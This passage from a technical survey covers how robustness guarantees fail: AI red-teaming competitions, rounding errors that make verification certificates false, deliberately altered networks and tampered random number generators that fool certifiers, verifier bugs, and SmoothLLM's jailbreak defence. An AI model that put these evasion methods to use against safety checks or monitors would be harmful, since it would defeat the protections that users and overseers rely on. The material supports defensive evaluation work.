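In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, no attack succeeded against some models in some scenarios. This does not prove that those models are secure in those scenarios, even though the competition averaged about 510 attempts for each pairing of its 13 models and 41 scenarios.

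But for every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition ended, so a count of zero may only mean that it ended too soon. If each attempt on a pair independently had a 0.5% chance of success, 500 attempts would all fail about 8% of the time.

The number of participants is also a poor measure of effort, because a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A scenario with no successful attacks might have had a dozen if one of them had worked on it instead. Organisers who want to support a claim that a target is secure should report how many strong attackers worked on it and for how long.

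Prizes influence where people spend their time. The 2025 competition rewarded the total number of breaks, which favours easy targets, but it also paid for speed and for being the first to break a model, which encourages people to attack models that nobody has broken yet. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack in each scenario, so participants had good reason to look for shorter attacks on scenarios that somebody had already broken.

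The prizes averaged less than $3 per success in the 2025 competition and less than $5 in the newer one. The best participants earned far more than that, but someone with a method for robbing a bank's customers through its AI assistant could earn even more, and would have little reason to reveal it in a competition.

What participants know can bias the result in either direction. Dziemian and colleagues showed them the whole conversation and the exact action the agent had to take. Because a real attacker would rarely know this much, they describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. That bound accounts for knowledge but not for effort or skill. An attacker with a much better method could exceed the measured rate even with less information, and so could one with access to the model's weights.

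The same caution applies to the 28 combinations that failed on Wang and colleagues' cars. The attacks were fixed designs from 2018 to 2022, computed on other models and never adjusted after a failure, so the experiment was in effect a static test set run on a real system. A determined attacker could buy the car, try one sticker after another on private land and keep whatever worked. The result is good evidence that these published attacks seldom work on cars when used unmodified, but very weak evidence that the cars would resist an attacker who improved the attack by testing it on them.

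As with an automated attack, a trial in which nobody breaks the defence is more convincing if the same attackers can break the undefended system. An organiser can give participants both versions, hide which is which, and pay more for breaking the harder one. If they break neither, the trial may have attracted people who were not skilled enough to test the defence.

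## Where guarantees fail: the network proved and the program run

A certificate covers every attack in the perturbation set, but it is a theorem about a mathematical function. People want a product to be safe, and inferring that from the theorem requires four premises.

1. The running program computes the function that the evaluator proved robust.
2. Every attack that matters lies in the perturbation set.
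3. The certificates cover the inputs that the product meets in use, and not merely test inputs that resemble them.
4. The certified property is the one on which harm depends.

Premises 2 to 4 depend on what the evaluator chose to prove, whereas premise 1 depends on the computer and is easy to take for granted. Brau and colleagues, for example, define certifiability as the ability to establish robustness by computation "on the deployed model". Most verifiers analyse an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results at almost every step. The verifier is also a program and may contain mistakes.

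### Why 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can equal zero

Computers usually store numbers in *floating point*, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion), but just above that only the even ones. So 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, and (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

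The result depends on the precision as well as the order of operations. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Each unit in a neural network often adds up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of these additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. A graphics processor computes parts of a sum at the same time, and the order of additions may differ between runs. The same weights can therefore compute slightly different functions on two machines, or on one machine at different times.

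*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the output that the network would produce in exact arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if they hold for every output that the deployed program can produce, given its precision and the possible orders of addition. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but this achieves only theoretical soundness.

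In one of their examples, a unit has to add 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In that order, the running total reaches 2⁵³ + 512, which the 64-bit format can represent, and the answer is 512. If the program instead starts from 2⁵³ and adds the ones singly, rounding discards each of them and the answer is 0. A verifier that bounds the sum in the original order finds that the answer can only be 512, however carefully the verifier rounds.

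The verifier could instead look for the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect this problem is NP-hard, and prove that obvious shortcuts, such as adding the largest numbers first, can miss the lowest result.

### Rounding errors in ordinary models

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for false certificates on unaltered test images. The simplest case is a linear classifier like the spam filter, where the exact ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary is |g(x)| divided by the length of the weight vector. If rounding makes the computed distance slightly too large, the certificate falsely covers a thin shell between the true radius and the computed one.

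They searched that shell for harmful inputs by moving each image straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then trying thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. They trained 45 linear classifiers, each to tell apart two digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attack worked on up to 23.24% of a classifier's test images. In another test, they found harmful versions of 9,671 images for an ordinary network with 100 hidden units, and an exact solver wrongly certified 1,531 of them, about 16%.

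These rates greatly overstate how often a certificate would be false in normal use, for two reasons. In the network test, Jin and colleagues first found the harmful image and then asked the solver about a radius equal to its distance, so every case lay at the edge of the radius. An evaluator who fixes the radius in advance would rarely test such a case. Jin and colleagues also counted an attack as a success if its computed distance was within the radius, although rounding can make the computed distance too small. When they required the true distance to be within the radius, the highest rate on the linear classifiers fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not apply this stricter rule to the neural networks.

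Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested certificates at radii used in practice. The certifier did all its arithmetic exactly, but the three image classifiers ran in 32-bit arithmetic. For every certified test image, Murray used PGD to search for another valid image within the radius that the running network classified differently, and found none.

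A failed search is weak evidence by itself, but the tiny rounding errors in these networks are a good explanation for the failure, because a certificate becomes false only if rounding uses up all of the spare margin. Murray did find false certificates for all three, but only by starting from points chosen very close to the decision boundary, and only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. The usual radii for these models are between 0.141 and 0.3.

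Lower precision makes the problem worse. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in deployed systems, some certificates were false at radii of up to about 0.009. That is still only about a fifteenth of the smallest radius normally used, but no longer negligible.

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every certified radius is not enough in general, because the error depends on the model and the data. They could easily construct a linear classifier with harmful inputs inside the certified radius even after subtracting 0.1. With input values in the billions, the error in the radius reached about 1,000. Image classifiers don't normally handle such large numbers, but a certifier that never computes the rounding error can't detect the exceptions.

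### Networks built to exploit rounding

Rounding errors are small in ordinary networks because nothing in training makes them large, but someone who supplies a network to others can make the errors as large as they like.

Szász and colleagues took an MNIST classifier that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to its input, and inserted a unit that computes a sum such as 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from its own weights. They connected the unit so that one result has no effect on the network and the other makes it give wrong answers. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version was accurate only in 32-bit arithmetic.

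Three more versions, Order1, Order2 and Order3, responded to the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight environments. Order1 failed in five, Order2 in one and Order3 in none. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, Order1's accuracy was 98.11% when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

They then gave the altered networks to ten verifier configurations, using 100 test images. A configuration passed if it refused to certify any image.

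- All ten passed on Order1.
- Six of the ten failed on Order2.
- All ten failed on Order3.
- All ten failed on a version that responded to a precision other than the one the verifier used.

The failures on Order3 are the least worrying, since the fault appeared in none of the tested environments. Szász and colleagues still count them as failures because nobody can list every order that a complex system might use. The failures on precision matter more in practice, because a developer may well verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and then run it in 32-bit.

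A developer who measured accuracy on the finished product would notice a fall to 0.11% at once, but only if the test matched normal use. Developers often test in batches because it is faster, while a live product may receive one image at a time. With Order1, testing in batches would have hidden the fault completely.

Murray produced false certificates with a simpler change that ordinary testing would not reveal. Murray added a million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic the change makes almost no difference. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the output layer's sums have large rounding errors, which remain after the million cancels out.

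Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently, though the search could have missed other cases. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and at least 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images).

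At the usual radii, rounding therefore poses little risk to a company that trains its own network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic. If the company instead downloads a network from a stranger, it can't rely on a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic, even if it computes the certificate itself.

### Weak points in the noise for randomised smoothing

Certificates from randomised smoothing depend on random noise as well as arithmetic. The proof assumes that any noisy copy of one input could also have come from a nearby input, which isn't quite true in floating point.

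Suppose a noisy value lies between 0.25 and 0.5, where 64-bit numbers are 2⁻⁵⁴ apart. If the original value was 0, the noisy value is the noise itself, and its last binary digit may be 0 or 1. If the original value was 1, the noise was between −0.75 and −0.5, where the numbers are twice as far apart, so the last digit of the sum is always 0. A base classifier that reads the last digit can therefore get information that the noise was supposed to hide.

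In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give an example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 despite a harmful input at distance 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10. Their corrected method needs only a fair coin for randomness, and is about as fast as the usual method for inputs with a limited set of values, such as ordinary image files. The two methods gave very similar certificates for the image classifiers they tested, which suggests that rounding has little effect on smoothing unless somebody designs the base classifier to exploit it.

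An attacker may also tamper with the source of the noise. Suppose the evaluator believes that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the generator produces 0.25. If the decision boundary is flat and 0.64 away from the input, about 99.5% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, instead of the 90% expected with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula r = σ Φ⁻¹(p) then gives 0.5 × 2.56 = 1.28, twice the true radius.

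A simple check of the noise would reveal such a large error but could miss subtler tampering. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) hid an attack in a random number generator, and the attack could overstate or understate robustness by up to 81 times. The tests suggested by NIST, the American standards institute, failed to detect it. The attack leaves the classifier and the certification code unchanged, so an evaluator who checked only those two would miss it.

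### Verifiers that make false claims

Some false certificates come from mistakes in the certifier, not from the deployed network's arithmetic. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in a Lipschitz certifier that Leino and others published in 2021.

- A bug made the certifier compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small for networks with small weights. An attacker who chooses a network's initial weights can exploit this, even if the victim then trains the network to be robust.
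- Another bug made it certify any input for which all classes received the same score. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, where a classifier is least robust. To exploit this, an attacker needs only to know the weights and submit an input, so honestly built networks are vulnerable too.
- Rounding in the certifier's own calculations could produce a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with very tiny weights. An attacker can exploit this in the same way as the first bug.

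The code also relied on power iteration, a method that approaches a layer's sensitivity from below and so underestimates it if it stops early.

To exploit the bug with small weights, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no special robustness. They repeatedly halved all the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's outputs and its true sensitivity essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. But they found harmful inputs within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

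An evaluator could have caught this without reading any code, by comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack.

That check works only if the attack finds something. In difficult cases, every attack may fail and no other verifier may be able to settle the question, so a false proof goes unchallenged. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the 2023 verification competition, where the tool Marabou reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers and no competitor could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

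The competition's penalty for wrong answers doesn't fully remove this risk. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns as many points as a real one if nobody can find a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues deal with this by building networks that they know contain a counterexample. The idea resembles Zimmermann and colleagues' test for weak attacks, but here the planted counterexample has to be hard for attacks to find, because verifiers often try a quick attack before attempting a proof.

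1. They choose an input and a random point in its perturbation set, and give that point a wrong label.
2. They train the network to give the wrong answer there, but only by a small margin, since a large one would make the point easier to find.
3. At the same time they use adversarial training to make the network answer correctly at other points in the set. They keep the attacks from several recent rounds of training, because otherwise each round tends to undo the previous ones.
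4. They run a stronger attack and discard every case in which it finds a counterexample.

The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It mixes these cases with ordinary ones so that developers can't assume every proof is wrong. It exposed bugs in three leading verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou). Huan Zhang, who helped design the benchmark, also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.

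The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version of the benchmark for the 2025 competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in it has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. This makes the benchmark easy to score, but also easier for a developer to treat as a special case.

A verifier that passes may still have a bug that these networks don't trigger. Ladner and colleagues describe a way to test the calculation itself, a check in the verifier ACT that runs sample inputs through the network and compares the results with the verifier's bounds. If a result falls outside the bounds, the bounds are wrong, even if the verifier's final answer is right.

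### Proving that the certifier is correct

Testing can miss bugs, so Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal specification. The new certifier uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers and a method that approaches each layer's sensitivity from above. The proof rules out all three flaws they had found.

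This was feasible because a Lipschitz certifier is a short program. Formally verifying a program takes roughly ten times as much effort as writing it, and a verifier that uses branch-and-bound on graphics processors is much larger and more complicated. Some verifiers instead write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check, so users need to trust only the checker. Zhou and colleagues note that this has so far worked only for specific verifiers.

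A proof about code also shows only that the code meets its specification. Tobler and colleagues' specification describes a network that calculates in exact arithmetic, and they acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. Murray tested their certifier, so the false certificates for the altered networks came from formally verified code. The code correctly certified the network as specified in exact arithmetic, but the running network computed a different function.

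### What a certificate that allows for rounding costs

Murray's certifier deals with the rounding in the deployed network. A Lipschitz constant can't do this directly, because rounding may change the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L for exact arithmetic and calculates separately how far the running network can depart from it. With a computed margin m at the original input, the certifier accepts a radius ε only if

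m − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ is the largest anywhere in the perturbation set. The proof needs both because L applies to the network in exact arithmetic, while the running network computes the margins at both the original and altered inputs with rounding. For the small network with a margin of 0.3 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, errors totalling 0.02 would reduce the certified radius from 0.15 to 0.14.

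The error bounds hold for any order of addition because Murray uses an upper limit that covers every order, rather than searching for the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is infeasible. Using this limit means the certifier rejects some inputs that are robust. The table gives certified accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic, with ℓ2 radii. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits.

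| Dataset | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

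Allowing for rounding errors lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where it falls by more than half. CIFAR-10 images contain many more numbers, which increases rounding errors, and the radius is smaller, which reduces the margin that the certificate requires even without rounding errors. On CIFAR-10, the average allowance for rounding was slightly larger than that margin. The size of the network doesn't explain the drop, because the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same design and loses less than one point.

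Much of the allowance covers error that does not actually occur. The last column shows what happens if the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before release, measures how far the results differ, and uses the measurements to tighten the bounds. On CIFAR-10 this recovers more than half of the loss.

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing at the usual radii on the deliberately altered networks. It takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. The main alternative that allows for 32-bit rounding, a mode of the older verifier ERAN, reached a certified accuracy of at most 0.02% on four of the five image datasets, even though Murray gave it a smaller set of perturbations to certify against.

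The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding is most likely to cause trouble. It covers only simple networks without the residual connections that most large models use, and it doesn't model the specialised operations of many AI chips. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but nobody has formally verified the certifier itself, which is about 2,000 lines of Python.

### Fixing the environment

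The other way to make premise 1 true is to control how the program runs. Szász and colleagues note that interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed program always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. They also mention an alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point and has a known limit on rounding error.

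A fixed environment is practical for a controller in a car or an aircraft, where the manufacturer chooses the chip and rarely changes the software. It is much harder to maintain for an online service that runs on several kinds of processor and groups requests into batches of different sizes. A new version of a library can change the order in which numbers are added, so the developer would have to repeat the verification after every update.

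The organisers of the 2026 verification competition had to specify an environment to decide which tool was right when two disagreed. In earlier years, they had allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the rules slightly. But this could make a robust case count as non-robust, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both be correct.

Under the new rules, Ladner and colleagues ran each claimed counterexample with specified versions of the software on an ordinary processor. A counterexample that meets every condition exactly can refute another tool's proof. If its outputs miss by at most 0.0001, it still earns full points but can't refute a proof. They acknowledge that specifying the versions makes the verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the software. If an input is close enough to the decision boundary, a different version could change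 the verdict on whether the network is robust.

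## Where guarantees fail: the attack assumed and the attack made

Even if the running program computes exactly the function that the evaluator proved robust, a certificate protects the product only if premises 2 to 4 also hold. A better verifier can't make any of these premises true. They are that the attacks that matter lie in the perturbation set, that the guarantee extends to the inputs the product receives in use, and that harm depends on the certified property.

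### Attacks outside the perturbation set

Most certificates for images cover a small ball of changes to the pixel values. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives a good reason for this choice. Nobody can write down all the images that a person would regard as equivalent, and if a second neural network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool that network too. A small ball is easy to define, and nearly everyone agrees that changes inside it shouldn't alter the answer. The paper therefore treats robustness inside the ball as a minimum requirement.

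That is a reason to want the property, but attackers may not stay inside the ball. Many ordinary changes to an input fall far outside it.

- **Shifts and rotations.** Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels that is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. A person would hardly notice, but the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is 9.8. The certified radii in earlier sections were at most 8/255 and 2.
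- **Patches.** A sticker may cover 1% of the image, but the attacker can change the pixels under it as much as they like.
- **Wording.** Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning with a single edit, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.
- **A different object.** An attacker who puts up a false sign isn't altering an original image, so there is no distance to measure.

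Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even faint noise can fall outside the certified ball if the attacker uses a different norm from the evaluator. For example, if an attacker changes every number in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, the photograph moves an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, which a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1 doesn't cover.

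In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and sorted attackers by what limits them.

| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | They found no convincing case |
| Keep the content of a given original | An illegal stream of a boxing match, whose viewers will put up with cropping or a border |
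| Look or sound normal | A disguise that gets a banned person past both a camera and the guards |
| Carry a payload | Spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Many of these attackers would benefit from a subtle change, but if it fails, they can try an obvious one, so a proof that subtle changes fail doesn't stop them. Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches, and somebody may still find a case that fits the first row. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, point out more generally that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not resemble any real one.

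### Valid certificates for wrong labels

An attacker who moves the input outside the certified ball can also obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. The small network from earlier sections answers correctly at (0.6, 0.2), with a certified radius of 0.15. If the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.3, the input becomes (0.3, 0.2), the margin is −0.3 and the answer is wrong. The nearest input with a different answer is again 0.15 away, so the wrong answer is certified with the same radius.

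In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) attacked image classifiers that had certified defences. Their attack penalises changes that are jagged, shift the overall colour or affect red, green and blue differently, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. The penalties make the result look like a gentle change in lighting. Against randomised smoothing, the attack searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same wrong label, because a strong majority produces a large certified radius.

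| Dataset | Noise level σ | Mean certified radius, natural images | Mean certified radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average, but this isn't true of ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. At those levels, a system that flagged images with small radii would have had some protection.

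They also attacked networks trained with interval bounds on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, their results imply that 46% to 50% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate, depending on the type of network. They give the figure as roughly 15% in the text, which doesn't match. The same networks gave only 42% to 46% of natural images a correct label with a certificate.

All these certificates were true, since no image within the stated radius had a different label. The original image lay outside that radius. Ghiasi and colleagues use sample pictures rather than a test on viewers to support the claim that the changes look natural, so it is less certain how many of the images people would fail to notice.

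### Certificates for patches, rotations and edits

The natural response is to certify against the changes that attackers do make. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, 2021) does this for patches. It masks part of the image in a series of different positions, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch. If the classifier gives the same label every time, PatchCleanser returns that label. If the labels disagree, it adds a second mask to decide which label to trust. An evaluator can certify an image by checking that the classifier is right under every pair of masks, because no single patch of the permitted size can then change the final answer.

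On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The attacker can place the patch anywhere in the image and put anything in it. The earlier *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) notes that such a guarantee also covers any other shape that fits inside the square.

But the guarantee doesn't cover two separate patches, or a thin strip across the whole image, even though a strip one pixel high covers less than 0.5% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. A sticker on a real sign also takes up more of the image as the car approaches. *CertMask* (2025), a more recent defence, still considers only square patches covering 1% to 3% of the image on ImageNet.

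Rotation needs a different method because it changes every pixel at once in a complicated way. According to *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), this makes rotation much harder to certify than a ball. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, which want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. The tool works on one image and one range of angles at a time.

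1. It rotates the image by several sample angles within the range.
2. For each pixel, it plots brightness against angle and fits one straight line below the sampled values and another above them.
3. It moves the lines apart far enough to allow for the angles between the samples, using a bound on how fast the pixel can change.
4. It passes the region between the lines to an ordinary verifier.

The same approach works for scaling, shearing and shifting, and runs up to 526 times faster than the tool it improves on. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), Yang, Laurel and colleagues had already built a verifier fast enough to run during training, and used it to check a network for autonomous driving.

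Such a proof holds for digital rotation, which differs from tilting a camera. Super-DeepG sets pixels outside the original picture to zero, so the corners of a rotated image turn black. A tilted camera would record more of the scene there. Changes in light or weather need separate proofs.

An evaluator can certify a text classifier against a set number of edits. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that a classifier that sorts news articles by topic had a certified accuracy of 84.7% against one inserted, deleted or replaced token, but only 14.5% against five. Few paraphrases of an article would stay within five edits.

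Each of these methods covers a new set of attacks, but an attacker can combine changes. Separate proofs for patches and rotations don't cover a rotated image with a patch on it. Premise 2 is most plausible where something physical limits the input, such as a camera mount that can tilt by only a few degrees.

### From the test set to live inputs

Certified accuracy is measured on a test sample, but Premise 3 requires the guarantee to extend to new inputs. A theorem by Mangal and colleagues partly supports this. If inputs with different true labels are always at least two radii apart, and the true label never changes within one radius of an input, then certified accuracy over the whole distribution of inputs is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius. A test sample gives a good estimate of certified accuracy over the distribution. For example, if a verifier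 certifies 66% of 10,000 randomly chosen images, a standard bound on sampling error puts the figure for the distribution above 64.5% with 99% confidence.

However, the product's inputs may come from a different distribution than the test set. A sign classifier tested on dry summer roads, for example, will have to classify signs in snow. Certified accuracy is also an average over originals that the attacker did not choose. An attacker who can choose the original would pick a sign from the 34% without a certificate.

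The remedy is to compute a certificate for each input as it arrives, and to *abstain*, or refuse to answer, when the certificate fails. If the attacker moved an image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the image that arrives. A certificate of radius ε for the arriving image therefore guarantees that both get the same label. *PatchCensor* (2021) applies the same idea to patches under the name "verified inference".

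The validity of a run-time certificate doesn't depend on the distribution of inputs. Snow may cause more abstentions and wrong labels, but it can't make a certificate false.

An attacker can also cause abstentions on purpose. Suppose a system built on the small network abstains unless the certified radius is at least 0.1, and an attacker can move the input by up to 0.1. At (0.6, 0.2) the radius is 0.15, so the unaltered input passes. The attacker lowers x₁ to 0.5, which reduces the margin to 0.1 and the radius to 0.05. The answer is still right, but the system abstains. To rule this out, the original input would need a radius of 0.2, twice the attacker's limit.

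A service that sorts photographs can send uncertified ones to a person, but a car can't stop at every sign it fails to certify. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption may therefore just need to make the car's classifier abstain.

### The cost of certifying live traffic

Verification speed matters more in a product, which has to certify each input before acting on it, than in an evaluation, where a test set can be certified overnight. Mangal and colleagues report that in 2021 leading verifiers could take up to five minutes per input and settled at most 80% of cases on a small network not trained for certification.

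Zargarbashi and colleagues collected the following figures for other methods on ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.14. The networks differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of the trade-off.

| Method | Network runs per image | Certified accuracy | The guarantee applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 2,000 | 56.1% | Each image |
| Lipschitz certificate (LipNeXt, two billion parameters) | 1 | 41.2% | Each image |
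| Proxy certificate | 51 | 48.5% | The average over images |

At 30 frames a second, randomised smoothing would need 60,000 runs of the model a second. A company could keep the delay short by doing these runs in parallel, but it would have to pay for enough processors.

The *proxy certificate* in the last row is Zargarbashi and colleagues' own proposal. Before deployment, they run the compute-intensive certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and choose a confidence threshold that very few of the uncertified images would pass. In use, the system adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence is above the threshold. The system uses most of the 51 runs to choose the label.

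On average, at most 5% of all inputs will be approved even though an attacker has changed their label. The proxy approved only 56% of images, so this limit would allow about 9% of approved images to be wrong. In the test, the error rate was 2.3% of all images.

This saving brings back the problem that run-time certificates were meant to solve. The 5% rate holds only if the original inputs come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold, and it can be higher for a particular class. An attacker who can choose the class or the original could therefore push the rate above 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets, and for deciding when to run the full certificate.

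Publishing run-time certificates also helps attackers, because each certificate gives a radius that a harmful change to the input must exceed. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this radius to skip regions where no harmful input can exist. It found minimal harmful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. Developers can avoid this by not disclosing the radius.

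### From a stable label to a safe vehicle

In some products, the label alone determines what the product does. A spam filter blocks a message if the label is "spam", so a guarantee about the label is almost a guarantee about what the user receives. In a vehicle, the label is only one step in determining what the vehicle does, so a guarantee about the label covers less of the vehicle's behaviour.

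Suppose a verifier certifies a car's sign classifier on a photograph of a stop sign. For the car to stop at a real sign, a detector has to find the sign in the camera frame and pass that part of the frame to the classifier. The software then has to combine the labels from successive frames, the planner has to decide to brake, and the brakes have to work. If an attacker makes the detector miss the sign, the certificate doesn't help because the classifier never receives the image. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over has the same effect, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

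A wrong label also may not cause an accident. Signs blow over or go missing, and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway. Misreading a limit of 30 as 20 makes the car slow down, while misreading it as 80 could kill somebody, but an ordinary certificate does not distinguish between these errors.

Stability alone can be worthless. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives every input the same label. It qualifies for a certificate on every image, but in a car it might label everything a stop sign. Certified accuracy would expose this particular fault.

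The best reply is to prove something closer to the harm. A verifier can check, for example, that the classifier never reports a speed limit higher than the true one. Mangal and colleagues also cite work on proving the safety of whole systems that steer by camera, in which more accurate vision models led to stronger guarantees. In one of these studies, the models tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust. This suggests that robustness can contribute to safety, but a correlation in a few systems doesn't show how much a certificate for the classifier adds to that safety.

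CaMeL goes further, because its guarantee covers an agent's actions, which are much closer to the harm than any label.

### SmoothLLM and the assumption behind its certificate

Robey and others introduced SmoothLLM in 2023 as a defence against jailbreaks, designed mainly for attacks that add a *suffix*, a computed string of characters, to a forbidden request. SmoothLLM relies on the fact that such suffixes often stop working if a few characters change.

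1. It makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The language model answers every copy, and a classifier judges which answers are jailbreaks.
3. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless answers.

Let α be the probability that the attack fails on a single copy. SmoothLLM blocks the attack if it fails on at least half of them, which happens with probability

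Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

To use the formula, the evaluator needs a value for α. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the original certificate, gets one by assuming that the prompt is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack always fails if at least k characters of the suffix change. The evaluator then only has to calculate how often k or more of the random replacements fall in the suffix.

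*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two small models from 2023. The attack success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. The assumption is therefore too optimistic, not "overly conservative" as the paper calls it, because some attacks it treats as stopped sometimes still succeed.

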